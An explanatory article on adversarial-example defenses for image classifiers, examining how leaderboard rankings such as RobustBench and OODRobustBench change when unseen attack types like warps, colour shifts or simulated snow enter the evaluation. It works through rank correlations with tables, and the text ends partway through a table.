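# How rankings of adversarial defenses change when new attack types are added to the evaluation

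## What is a defense ranking, and what does it mean for a new attack to reorder it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake on it. The input is usually a photograph. In one example from OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), the red, green and blue values in a picture of a black swan each change by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person can still classify the altered picture, but a standard neural network confidently misclassifies it.

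A defense is a way of building or modifying a classifier so that such alterations stop working. A defense ranking orders defended classifiers by how many altered images they still classify correctly. By late 2020, researchers had written more than 2,000 papers on adversarial examples, and many promising defenses had failed against better attacks, so researchers rely heavily on rankings to tell which ideas worked. Most rankings use a single kind of alteration.

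### What the attacker may do

An attacker who can change an image without limit will always succeed, so researchers fix a threat model, which is the set of changes an attacker may make, with a limit on their size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) denotes this set Δ. A change δ from Δ succeeds against an image x if the classifier's top-scoring class for x + δ differs from the true label. Researchers choose Δ small enough that no change in it should alter the true label.

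The most common sets use Lp norms. A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, and the difference between the original and the altered image is another list of the same length. A norm measures the size of that second list. L∞ is the largest absolute change to any single value, L2 is the Euclidean length, and L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. The limit on the norm is called the budget, ε.

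The L∞ and L2 sets overlap, but neither contains the other. CIFAR-10, the small-image dataset behind much of this research, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The customary L∞ budget lets an attacker change every number by up to 8/255. Changing all of them by the full amount gives a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the customary L2 budget of 0.5. An L2 attacker can instead use the whole 0.5 on one number, which moves it about sixteen times further than the L∞ budget allows.

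Non-Lp attacks warp the image, shift its colours, or overlay simulated fog or snow, with settings that an optimizer tunes to cause a mistake. A warp of a pixel or two makes little difference to a human viewer, but it can change many pixel values enough to exceed an Lp budget. Croce and colleagues themselves describe robustness to small Lp changes as necessary but not sufficient.

The threat model enters the defense as well as the test. Adversarial training, the most successful family of defenses, attacks the model while it learns. For each batch of training images an attack looks for the change in Δ that raises the model's loss (its measure of error) the most, and the training step then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on those altered images:

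minimize over θ the average of [ max over δ in Δ of Loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Whoever trains the model must choose a Δ for that formula. The attack type used there is a seen attack for that model, and any type not used to build it is an unseen attack. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) notes that researchers train and test most defenses against the same adversary, although real developers are unlikely to know every attack their system will encounter.

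Nearly all of this work scores defenses by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every change in Δ. Computing this exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, so evaluators run an attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. Every empirical score in a ranking is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A better attack can only lower the score, and a badly tuned one makes a weak model look strong. Certification methods prove lower bounds, but these often fall far below the true value.

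### How a single-norm leaderboard works

RobustBench is the standard public leaderboard for image classifiers. It keeps a separate list for each combination of dataset and threat model. CIFAR-10 has one list for L∞ at 8/255 and another for L2 at 0.5, while the L∞ list for ImageNet uses 4/255. Croce and colleagues chose threat models that match the ones the submitters trained against, so the L∞ list ranks models by their robustness to a type of attack they saw in training.

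Each score starts from AutoAttack, a package of four attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it because published evaluations kept failing. The usual attack at the time was projected gradient descent (PGD), which computes which direction of pixel change raises the loss, takes a step that way, pulls the result back inside the perturbation budget, and repeats. Croce and Hein traced many of its failures to a fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to step in. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large constant has this effect without changing its decisions.

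Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are improved versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far. One keeps the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that divides the gap between the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring other class by another gap between output scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't affect it. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random modifications per image. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images the earlier attacks failed on, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, but on more than 50 models from 35 papers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and the drop was over 10% for 13 models.

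All four attacks are different methods of searching the same set Δ for a bad L∞ change, and none of them looks for a warp or a snowfall. Adding another search method to an evaluation tightens the upper bound, while adding another type of attack changes what the evaluation measures.

RobustBench excludes from its ranking models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimization loop for each prediction, because evaluations with standard attacks tend to overestimate their robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomized model at the same L∞ budget, under a version of AutoAttack for random models. That is higher than any result in the ranking, but the model is ineligible because it is randomized.

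In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 L∞ list held 98 defended models. The top model was WideResNet-94-16, a large convolutional network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of ordinary test images correctly and 73.71% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a preprint from June, also lists it first. In late 2020, the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* was 65.87%.

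This one list contains two rankings, depending on which accuracy figure is used. The second-place model is the leading network with an added operation called MeanSparse. Its robust accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, which would put it first, but a further attack, adapted to get usable gradients through the added operation, cut that to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks by best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation, so the network without MeanSparse leads. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, ranks by the AutoAttack column and names the MeanSparse model the most robust. The same swap occurs at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, where the MeanSparse model falls from 44.78% to 42.25%, just behind a model at 42.66%.

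### Putting a number on agreement

A rank correlation expresses how far two orderings of the same items agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite ones. The two usual measures are Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau. With n items and no ties, let d be the difference between an item's rank in one ordering and its rank in the other. Then

rho = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Tau works with pairs. A pair is concordant if both orderings put the same item ahead, and it is a reversal if they disagree. With C concordant pairs and D reversals,

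tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The top seven models on the CIFAR-10 list make a small worked case, with ranks counted among these seven only.

| Model | AutoAttack | Rank | Best known | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 2 | 73.71% | 1 | 1 |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 1 | 73.10% | 2 | 1 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 71.59% | 4 | 71.59% | 3 | 1 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 5 | 71.07% | 4 | 1 |
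| WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 6 | 70.69% | 5 | 1 |
| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 7 | 69.71% | 6 | 1 |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 3 | 68.94% | 7 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 22, so rho is 1 − 132/336, or about 0.61. Five of the 21 pairs are reversed, because the top two models swap places and four models overtake the one in the last row. Tau is therefore (16 − 5)/21, or about 0.52. Rho squares the differences, so that one model's fall accounts for most of rho's drop below 1, while tau counts the fall as four reversals.

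The same calculation over all 98 defended models gives a rho of about 0.999. Scores range from zero to nearly 74%, and only a handful of models change rank. A correlation across such a wide range of models can be very close to 1 even when the top-ranked model changes. This reordering comes entirely from stronger searches within one threat model, not from a new type of distortion. Some of those searches were needed because of gradient masking, where an attack fails for lack of informative gradients.

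### Disagreement between attacks and change in the ranking

Adding a new type of attack raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the defenses rank in the same order under both attacks, which rho and tau measure. The second is whether the combined ranking, which orders the defenses by one score computed over both attacks, differs from the old ranking. The combined ranking can stay the same even if the defenses rank completely differently under the two attacks.

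Three hypothetical defenses, A, B and C, score 60, 57 and 54 on the seen attack. Two possible new attacks would each reverse this order. The narrow one would leave the scores close together, while the wide one would spread them out.

| | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen attack | 60 | 57 | 54 | A, B, C |
| Narrow new attack | 10 | 11 | 12 | C, B, A |
| Average of seen and narrow | 35 | 34 | 33 | A, B, C |
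| Wide new attack | 10 | 20 | 30 | C, B, A |
| Average of seen and wide | 35 | 38.5 | 42 | C, B, A |

Both new attacks reverse the seen attack's ranking of the three defenses, from 1, 2, 3 to 3, 2, 1. The squared rank differences sum to 8, so rho is 1 − 48/24 = −1. All three pairs are reversed, so tau is also −1. Yet the average keeps the old order when the narrow attack is added and reverses it when the wide one is added.

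The results differ because the two attacks spread the defenses' scores by different amounts. A leads B by 3 points on the seen attack, so an equal-weight average puts B ahead only if B leads by more than 3 on the new attack. B leads by 1 under the narrow attack, which leaves A ahead, and by 10 under the wide attack, which puts B ahead. Rank correlations don't measure the size of these leads. An evaluator who averages ranks instead of scores gets a three-way tie with either attack.

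The number of attacks of each type also matters, because a plain average gives more weight to types with more attacks. With three attacks that score like the narrow one, A, B and C tie at 22.5. With four, A averages 20, B 20.2 and C 20.4, so C ranks first. A benchmark with one L∞ attack and many weather attacks can therefore rank a different defense first than a benchmark with one of each, even if no individual score changes.

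A worst-case score, which gives each defense the lower of its two scores, reverses the order with either new attack. The results are 10, 11 and 12 with the narrow attack and 10, 20 and 30 with the wide one. Every defense does worse on the new attack than on the seen one, so the seen attack doesn't affect the score. With the narrow attack, each place in the ranking depends on a one-point difference.

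AutoAttack takes its worst case image by image, and a strict evaluator would do the same across attack types, crediting a defense only for images that survive both. That score depends on how much the two sets of surviving images overlap, which the two percentages don't show. If surviving one attack is independent of surviving the other, A, B and C keep about 6.0%, 6.3% and 6.5% with the narrow attack, which again reverses the ranking. But if all of A's survivors under the narrow attack also survive the seen one, while only two-thirds of C's do, A beats C by 10% to 8%. Overlap can therefore change the image-by-image ranking even when two attacks have a rho of exactly 1, whereas taking the average or the lower of the two scores cannot change the ranking in that case.

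Which score is right depends on where the inputs come from. A worst-case score suits an opponent who knows the model and can choose whichever attack works. An average makes more sense when distortions occur with some frequency and no opponent chooses them, and RobustBench uses averages on its separate lists for natural corruptions. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), which ranks 16 CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks, found that no defense did better than random guessing in the worst case.

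Not everyone accepts that an unseen attack belongs in the score. Croce and colleagues relay a critique of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for averaging over attacks instead of taking the worst case, and for testing models outside the threat model they were trained for. The second complaint has some merit, because a defense built for L∞ changes at 8/255 is not claimed to resist fog, and failing there does not refute its claim. But a buyer who sees a defense ranked "most robust" on a leaderboard may well assume that it does resist fog. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result on their own benchmark does not guarantee safety in deployment, and they name unseen perturbations as a candidate for a future list.

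## How closely do rankings on seen and unseen attacks agree across many models?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, ran the largest study of this question. They tested 706 image classifiers, nearly all of them adversarially trained, and compared each model's score on its seen attack with its scores under unfamiliar conditions. Their main result is that the seen score predicts the unfamiliar ones almost linearly. They also found that robustness to Lp attacks correlates weakly with robustness to most non-Lp attacks. Both findings hold because most of the unfamiliar conditions behind the main result don't involve a new attack.

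### What OODRobustBench tests

The name refers to out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness, meaning robustness under conditions that differ from those in training. Of the 706 models, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 against L∞ changes, 239 on CIFAR-10 against L2 changes, and 56 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, against L∞ changes. All of these used the same budgets as RobustBench's lists. The remaining 15 were trained against non-Lp attacks or ordinary image corruptions. Li and colleagues took 187 models from RobustBench and published papers and trained the rest themselves, mostly by varying the architecture, settings and adversarial training method.

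The benchmark changes either the images or the attack. It changes the images by using four collections of new photographs and 15 corruptions, such as fog, blur and noise, each at five strengths. All 79 of these image sets are tested with the seen attack, so a model trained on L∞ changes is tested on L∞ changes to a foggy picture, for example. The benchmark changes the attack by running six attacks that the model did not train on, using ordinary test images.

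With the seen attack on ordinary images as a baseline, this comes to 86 tests per model. For 706 models, that makes 60,716 tests, which matches the 60.7K evaluations that Li and colleagues report. Only six of the 86 tests, about 7%, use an unseen attack.

Two of the six unseen attacks are Lp attacks. One uses the training norm with a larger budget, and the other uses a different norm. According to OODRobustBench's website, the limits for CIFAR-10 models trained on L∞ are 12/255 for L∞ changes and 0.5 for L2 changes, while the limits for those trained on L2 are 1 for L2 changes and 8/255 for L∞ changes. The limits for the ImageNet models are 8/255 for L∞ and 1 for L2.

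The other four are non-Lp attacks, with settings from an earlier paper by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi:

- ReColor applies one colour mapping to the whole image, so that all pixels of the same colour change in the same way. Its budget is 0.06.
- StAdv warps the image by moving pixels slightly. Its budget is 0.05.
- PPGD and LPA both limit a perceptual distance called LPIPS to 0.5. LPIPS compares two images by the responses they produce inside a neural network, and its designers built it to follow human judgements of similarity.

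PPGD and LPA search the same set of allowed changes by different methods, so the six attacks cover only five threat models. A plain average over the six attacks counts the perceptual threat model twice.

For the Lp attacks, Li and colleagues used MM5, which is about 32 times as fast as AutoAttack. On the seen attack, MM5's results for the RobustBench models were generally within half a point of AutoAttack's. The researchers re-tested the two exceptions with a stronger version of MM5.

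### The fit for each unseen attack

For each unseen attack, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a model's unseen score from its seen score. They report the fit as R², the share of the variation in unseen scores that the line accounts for. R² is 1 if every model lies exactly on the line and 0 if the line doesn't help. It is the square of the ordinary linear correlation, so an R² of 0.29 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54. The preprint of October 2023 gives these values:

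| Unseen attack | CIFAR-10, trained on L∞ | CIFAR-10, trained on L2 | ImageNet, trained on L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same norm, larger budget | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Other norm | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| ReColor | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| PPGD | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| StAdv | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| LPA | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Average of all six | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Raising the attack budget within the same norm adds little information, at least across this many models, while switching the norm adds more. For models trained on L∞, ReColor behaves much like an Lp attack, perhaps because it also limits how far each colour value may move. The other three attacks are less like Lp attacks. Among CIFAR-10 models trained on L∞, the score on seen attacks accounts for a tenth of the variation in scores under warping and almost none under LPA.

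LPA's low R² values may mean that the attack is too strong to separate most models, rather than that it ranks them in a different order. Li and colleagues extended each line to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness to its seen attack. For the CIFAR-10 L∞ models, LPA's line had the lowest end point of the six, close to zero. If nearly every model fails against LPA, there is little variation in the scores to predict.

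R² also measures how well scores fit a line, but a ranking depends only on their order. For the CIFAR-10 L∞ models in the preprint, seen scores have a rank correlation of 0.98 with the average of the two unseen Lp attacks and 0.85 with the average of the four unseen non-Lp attacks. If these are Spearman coefficients and the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one pair of models in sixteen changes order between the seen and unseen rankings for Lp attacks, and about one pair in six for non-Lp attacks.

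Even when models are ranked by their average on the non-Lp attacks, the order is mostly the same as on the seen attacks. But that average includes ReColor, which has a much better fit than StAdv, PPGD and LPA. Li and colleagues don't give separate rank correlations for those three in the text, but judging by the R² values, these correlations are probably lower.

A model's robustness to the seen attack on changed images predicts its robustness to some non-Lp attacks slightly better. On ImageNet, using it raises the R² for StAdv from 0.52 to 0.66, but it does not improve the R² for LPA in either group of models trained on L∞.

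### Why the headline correlation is so high

The evidence for a strong linear trend comes mainly from the changed images. For CIFAR-10 models trained on L∞, robustness on ordinary images predicts robustness on the 19 kinds of changed images with an R² between 0.81 and 0.99, but those tests still use the type of attack the models were trained on. The preprint's abstract reports a strong correlation "under many distribution shifts". *OODRobustBench* (2024), the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, omits that qualification from its abstract, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that the correlation extends to unseen attacks in general.

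Averaging hides the weak correlations as well. The six-attack average has an R² of 0.84 for the CIFAR-10 L∞ models, although three of its six attacks are below 0.3. The fitted lines show how this happens. Each extra point of seen robustness goes with 0.66 points on the average of the two Lp attacks and 0.37 points on the average of the four non-Lp ones:

slope of the six-attack average = (2 × 0.66 + 4 × 0.37) / 6 ≈ 0.47

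The two Lp attacks supply 1.32 of the 2.80 in the numerator. They are a third of the attacks and account for 47% of the slope. ReColor probably supplies much of the rest. An attack that hardly varies with the seen score adds scatter to the average but doesn't remove the trend that the others put there. (What a slope below one means for overfitting is a separate question from how well the line fits.)

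Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that robustness to adversarial examples is independent of robustness to perturbations such as blur, noise and rotation. This older result seems to conflict even with the trend on changed images, but they tested blurred images without an attack, while the images in OODRobustBench are both blurred and attacked.

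Li and colleagues also checked how well robustness to seen attacks predicts plain accuracy on changed images. For CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ attacks, the R² was only 0.18, much closer to the 2019 conclusion. On ImageNet it was 0.89. They attribute the poor fit on CIFAR-10 to their own weaker models, many of which were accurate but not robust. The choice of models can apparently affect whether two kinds of robustness look related.

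### What the published ranks combine

OODRobustBench's published "OOD" rank is based on the mean of two scores, one for changed images under the seen attack and one for unseen attacks on ordinary images. A model can therefore move in rank because of the changed images alone. Li and colleagues single out two large moves, one of which comes mostly from noisy images and the other from unseen attacks.

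The first is a model trained with HAT (helper-based adversarial training), which adds training examples meant to reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy. It ranks 22nd on the seen attack and 57th on the OOD score. Its robust accuracy drops by 43 points on images with impulse noise, 46 with Gaussian noise and 38 with shot noise, compared with average drops of 12, 9 and 8. These drops exceed the averages by a total of 98 points, which lowers HAT's average over the 15 corruptions by about 6.5 points. Corruptions make up half of the changed-image score, and that score is half of the OOD score, so the excess lowers HAT's OOD score by about 1.6 points.

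Without that loss, HAT would score about 34.3 instead of 32.65. It would then rank between the models in 27th and 35th place in the published table, which score 34.80 and 34.09. Noise therefore explains well over half of its fall. Unseen attacks explain a smaller part, since HAT averages 30.20 on them, about a point less than two models with slightly lower seen scores. None of the three other HAT models on RobustBench shows the collapse, so it is not a general property of the method.

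The second model uses HE (hypersphere embedding), which compares an image's internal features with each class by their angle and ignores their length. It rises from 70th to 3rd. On changed images it scores 32.45, and its two nearest neighbours in the published table score 32.95 and 32.07. On unseen attacks it averages 46.20, against 31.84 and 27.89 for those neighbours. Li and colleagues put it 16 points above the value predicted from its seen score. If HE had the lower neighbour's unseen average, its OOD score would be about 30.2, close to that of the model in 89th place. Its rise therefore comes entirely from the unseen attacks, whether or not it would score as well against stronger versions of them.

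### Ranking the models on unseen attacks alone

The published table has a separate column for the six-attack average, so the changed images can be left out. It lists 20 CIFAR-10 models trained on L∞. Ranking them among themselves by their seen scores and then by that column gives squared rank differences that add up to 360.5, with one tie. Rho is then

1 − (6 × 360.5) / (20 × 399) ≈ 0.73

Of the 190 pairs of models, 37 switch order between seen and unseen attacks. HE moves from 16th to 2nd, which accounts for 14 of the 37 reversals and contributes 196 to the sum of squared rank differences, 360.5. Spearman's rho for the other 19 models is about 0.88. A model by Xu and colleagues has the next largest rise, from 10th to 3rd, and HAT falls from 12th to 17th.

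The rankings agree much less closely among the ten models with the highest scores on seen attacks, where rho is about 0.40. In the benchmark's other two published tables, rho for the top ten is higher than this but still lower than for the full list.

| Table | Models | Rho, all models | Rho, top ten by seen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained on L∞ | 20 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 | 19 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
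| ImageNet, trained on L∞ | 20 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

These figures are rough because the 20 models are not a random sample of the several hundred that Li and colleagues tested. They chose which rows to print, and they marked the severe ranking discrepancies in red. HE may well be in the table because it is unusual, in which case 0.73 understates the typical agreement.

The other bias is that two of the six attacks in the column are Lp attacks, which should make the two rankings look more alike. The table doesn't give separate scores for the four non-Lp attacks, but they can be estimated because the fitted line for the Lp attacks, with an R² of 0.98, predicts each model's average on those two quite well. Subtracting that prediction from the column and ranking what remains gives a rho of roughly 0.55 for the 20 models. Many of the estimates are within a point of each other, so the second decimal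 of rho isn't meaningful, but the drop from 0.73 is about what the table of R² values suggests.

### Restriction of range

Why would the best ten models agree less than all 20? One reason is restriction of range. A correlation depends on how widely the models vary as well as on how the two scores are related. Suppose that each unseen score equals a constant plus b times the seen score, plus some scatter unrelated to the seen score. With V for the variance of the seen scores and S for the variance of the scatter, the linear correlation r satisfies

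r² = b²V / (b²V + S)

Shrinking V lowers r even if b and S stay the same. The seen scores of the 20 CIFAR-10 L∞ models range from 43.33% to 70.76%, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. Those of the top ten range from 64.74% to 70.76%, with a standard deviation of about 2. If b is 0.5, close to the fitted slope, and the scatter has a standard deviation of 2 points, the formula gives a correlation of 0.87 for all 20 models and 0.45 for the top ten. This drop is about as large as the one in the table, even though the calculation uses the same slope and scatter for both groups.

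The exact value of 0.40 deserves little weight. Eight of the top ten models have unseen scores within 2.5 points of each other, so a modest gain or loss on unseen attacks can move a model past most of the others. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the model by Xu and colleagues. Leaving it out raises rho for the other nine to about 0.80.

The relevant figure depends on the decision. An old adversarially trained network and a recent one differ by 10 or 20 points, so their order on seen attacks will probably hold on unseen ones. The third and eighth entries on a leaderboard fall within the narrow range, where the seen ranking is a much less reliable guide to performance on unseen attacks.

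Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed weaker models. For CIFAR-10 models trained on L∞, the fits for ReColor and for the other norm got worse. The clearest drop was for images with impulse noise under the seen attack, where R² fell from 0.81 to 0.21 when they kept only models whose ordinary and robust accuracies added up to at least 130. For CIFAR10.1, a set of new photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10, R² only fell from 0.99 to 0.97. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker fits to the public models, which perform better than their own and use a wider variety of training methods. That would increase S while the cut reduces V.

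Removing models can also raise a correlation. Among CIFAR-10 models trained on L2, excluding the weaker models improved the fit for most unseen attacks. The networks that Li and colleagues had trained followed a different trend line from the public ones, most visibly under PPGD, and pooling the two groups had obscured both trends. A correlation across hundreds of models thus depends partly on who trained them, so a figure from one collection does not apply to another.

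### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Changing ε can reorder defenses, despite the near-perfect fit for a larger budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measured robust accuracy over a range of budgets and found that the curves of different models can cross. Moving ε away from RobustBench's usual value changed the position of nearly every defense. On CIFAR-10, 17 defenses moved at least five places under L2, and on ImageNet all ten moved at least two places under L∞.

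This is compatible with the high R² values. Li and colleagues tested one larger budget on a wide collection of models, whereas Scionis and colleagues varied the budget and counted changes in rank. In OODRobustBench's L2 table, only 3 points separate 6th place from 11th, so a model can move five places and still be close to the fitted line. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defenses by the total gap, across the whole range of budgets, between each defense's curve and the best curve available at each budget. Evaluators would then not have to choose ε, but they would still have to choose the norm.

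Other recent comparisons are smaller or measure something slightly different. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.97 between the results of L2 and L∞ attacks on networks that predict brain activity. That correlation compares results for individual voxels (small volumes of brain tissue), pooled over models, people and brain regions, rather than rankings of models. The order of the models did change slightly between the two attacks.

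*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) finds a rank correlation of 0.64 between two ways of testing adversarial robustness, one of which is AutoAttack. Most of the models had no adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the mean score dropped from 0.20 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03, while the few adversarially trained models kept scores of around 0.6 to 0.7. Much of the disagreement is probably about the order of models that all practically failed, which is another case of restriction of range, this time caused by the attack.

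In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), the order of the defenses changes with the attack used to compare them. The paper compares networks trained on different attacks, including L∞ changes and FGSM, which takes a single step along the gradient. The L∞ network looked the most robust when each network faced only its own training attack, but under a very strong FGSM attack it lost 0.721 of its accuracy, while the FGSM network lost 0.326.

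Part of the L∞ network's lead came from an easier test. At the same nominal budget, an undefended network lost 0.232 under FGSM but only 0.055 under the L∞ attack. FGSM normally stays within an L∞ budget, so a thorough L∞ search should do at least as much damage. The comparison therefore reflects differences between the attacks as much as differences between the networks.

The closest parallel outside image classification is in network intrusion detection. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested four detectors on altered versions of known attacks and on attack families left out of training. Every detector did much better on the altered versions, by margins from 23.5 points for a random forest to 71.8 for a transformer. Robustness to the altered versions only roughly predicted how the detectors ranked on the unseen families. Four detectors can be ordered in 24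 ways, so even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 24.

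## Which leading defenses fall, and which low-ranked ones rise, under unfamiliar distortions?

Even when two rankings mostly agree, individual defenses can move many places, as HE and HAT did in OODRobustBench. Most of the clearest falls are among networks trained on L∞ perturbations. Networks trained on L2 perturbations or on a perceptual distance overtake them, as do some large networks with no adversarial training.

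Almost every defense loses accuracy under an unfamiliar attack, but it drops in rank only if other defenses lose less.

### Eight new attacks on ImageNet

Kaufmann and colleagues built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA, reusing the name of an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers. It has eight core attacks:

- Wood overlays a pattern of concentric rings.
- Glitch greys out the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar.
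- JPEG alters the image in the compressed form that a JPEG file stores, then converts it back to pixels.
- Gabor covers parts of the image with patterned noise.
- Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons.
- Pixel lowers the resolution of the image block by block.
- Elastic warps the image.
- Snow adds snowflakes.

PGD tunes each attack's settings, such as the intensity of each snowflake, within a budget. The overall score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy or UA2, is a model's mean accuracy over the eight attacks at a medium budget:

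UA2 = (accuracy under Wood + accuracy under Glitch + … + accuracy under Snow) / 8

The rules forbid training on any of the eight attacks. Human raters picked the right label for 91.2% of the attacked images, compared with 95.4% of ordinary ones, so most attacked images remain recognizable. Glitch is the least convincing attack because raters marked 16% of its images as corrupted or ambiguous.

Kaufmann and colleagues give both scores for ten models. The L∞ score comes from PGD with a budget of 4/255.

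| Model | Adversarial training | L∞ | Rank | UA2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base | L∞, 4/255 | 58.0 | 1 | 22.3 | 3 |
| ViT-base | L∞, 4/255 | 57.1 | 2 | 25.8 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | L∞, 8/255 | 38.9 | 3 | 10.0 | 8 |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 34.1 | 4 | 13.9 | 7 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | none | 15.3 | 5 | 27.7 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | none | 0.5 | 6 | 6.1 | 9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | none | 0.0 | 7= | 19.2 | 4 |
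| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | none | 0.0 | 7= | 17.7 | 5 |
| Swin-base | none | 0.0 | 7= | 15.2 | 6 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 0.0 | 7= | 1.6 | 10 |

ResNet and ConvNeXt are families of convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are transformers. DINOv2 is a transformer trained on a very large image collection without labels, and CutMix is a way of mixing training images. Spearman's rho between the two rankings is only about 0.35. But Kaufmann and colleagues chose these models either for their unusually good combination of scores or as baselines, so the figure is weak evidence about a typical collection.

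When models are ranked by UA2 instead of L∞ accuracy, the L∞-trained ResNet-50 falls from third to eighth. ConvNeXt-V2-large, which has 0% accuracy under the L∞ attack, scores more than nine points higher than the ResNet-50 on UA2. DINOv2 rises from fifth to first, ahead of an L∞-trained ConvNeXt whose L∞ accuracy is nearly four times DINOv2's.

The models that drop the most places are different from those that lose the most accuracy. The L∞-trained ViT scores 31 points lower on UA2 than on L∞ but stays second. The L∞-trained ResNet-50 loses 29 points and drops five places, because four other models score above it by ten points or less.

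DINOv2's first place is the least reliable of these results. A stronger set of L∞ attacks cuts its accuracy from 15.3% to 0.0%, while the L∞-trained ResNet-50 only drops from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight core attacks also rely on PGD, so DINOv2's UA2 score may be too high. Its entire lead over the L∞-trained ConvNeXt comes from the Kaleidoscope attack, where DINOv2 scores 46.2% and ConvNeXt scores 2.5%.

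### Why undefended networks can overtake defended ones

Besides having a different defense, ConvNeXt-V2-large is newer and much larger than the L∞-trained ResNet-50, and it was trained on more images. Comparing networks with the same architecture is a fairer test of L∞ training.

On that comparison, L∞ training raises the UA2 of a ResNet-50 from 1.6 to 10.0. An undefended ConvNeXt the size of ConvNeXt-base (89 million parameters) scores 9.7, while the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base scores 22.3. The fall of the L∞-trained ResNet-50 is therefore not evidence that its training weakened it against unfamiliar attacks.

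Better network design and pretraining can help as much as adversarial training. An undefended ConvNeXt-V2 with 28.6 million parameters, slightly more than a ResNet-50 has, scores 9.8, almost level with the L∞-trained ResNet-50. The previous ConvNeXt scores 5.1 at about the same size. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the difference to a new normalization layer and to self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from images without using labels.

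The ranking also depends on whether anyone optimizes the distortion. Kaufmann and colleagues ran the attacks on six ResNet-50 models with and without optimization:

| ResNet-50 version | Without optimization | With optimization (UA2) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| AugMix | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| Undefended | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| L2-trained | 43.2 | 13.9 |
| L∞-trained | 40.6 | 10.0 |

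DeepAugment, Mixup and AugMix modify the training images without attacking the model. They lead when the snow or wood grain distortion is random, but the two adversarially trained models lead when an attacker tunes it. The correlation (rho) between results under random and attacker-tuned distortions is about −0.54.

The adversarially trained models classify only about 55% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76% for the undefended network. Random distortions are too mild for the trained models' robustness to make up that difference. Someone choosing a classifier for bad weather could therefore rank these six models very differently from someone worried about an attacker who imitates bad weather.

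### L∞-trained networks under L2 attacks

Rankings can also reverse under distortions less exotic than wood grain. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) used AutoAttack to test L∞-trained and L2-trained ResNet-50 models under both norms on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 budgets were 8/255 for L∞ and 1 for L2, which is twice RobustBench's L2 budget.

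| Dataset | Training | Accuracy under L∞ | Accuracy under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 49.0 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 39.5 | 47.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | L∞ | 55.7 | 3.7 |
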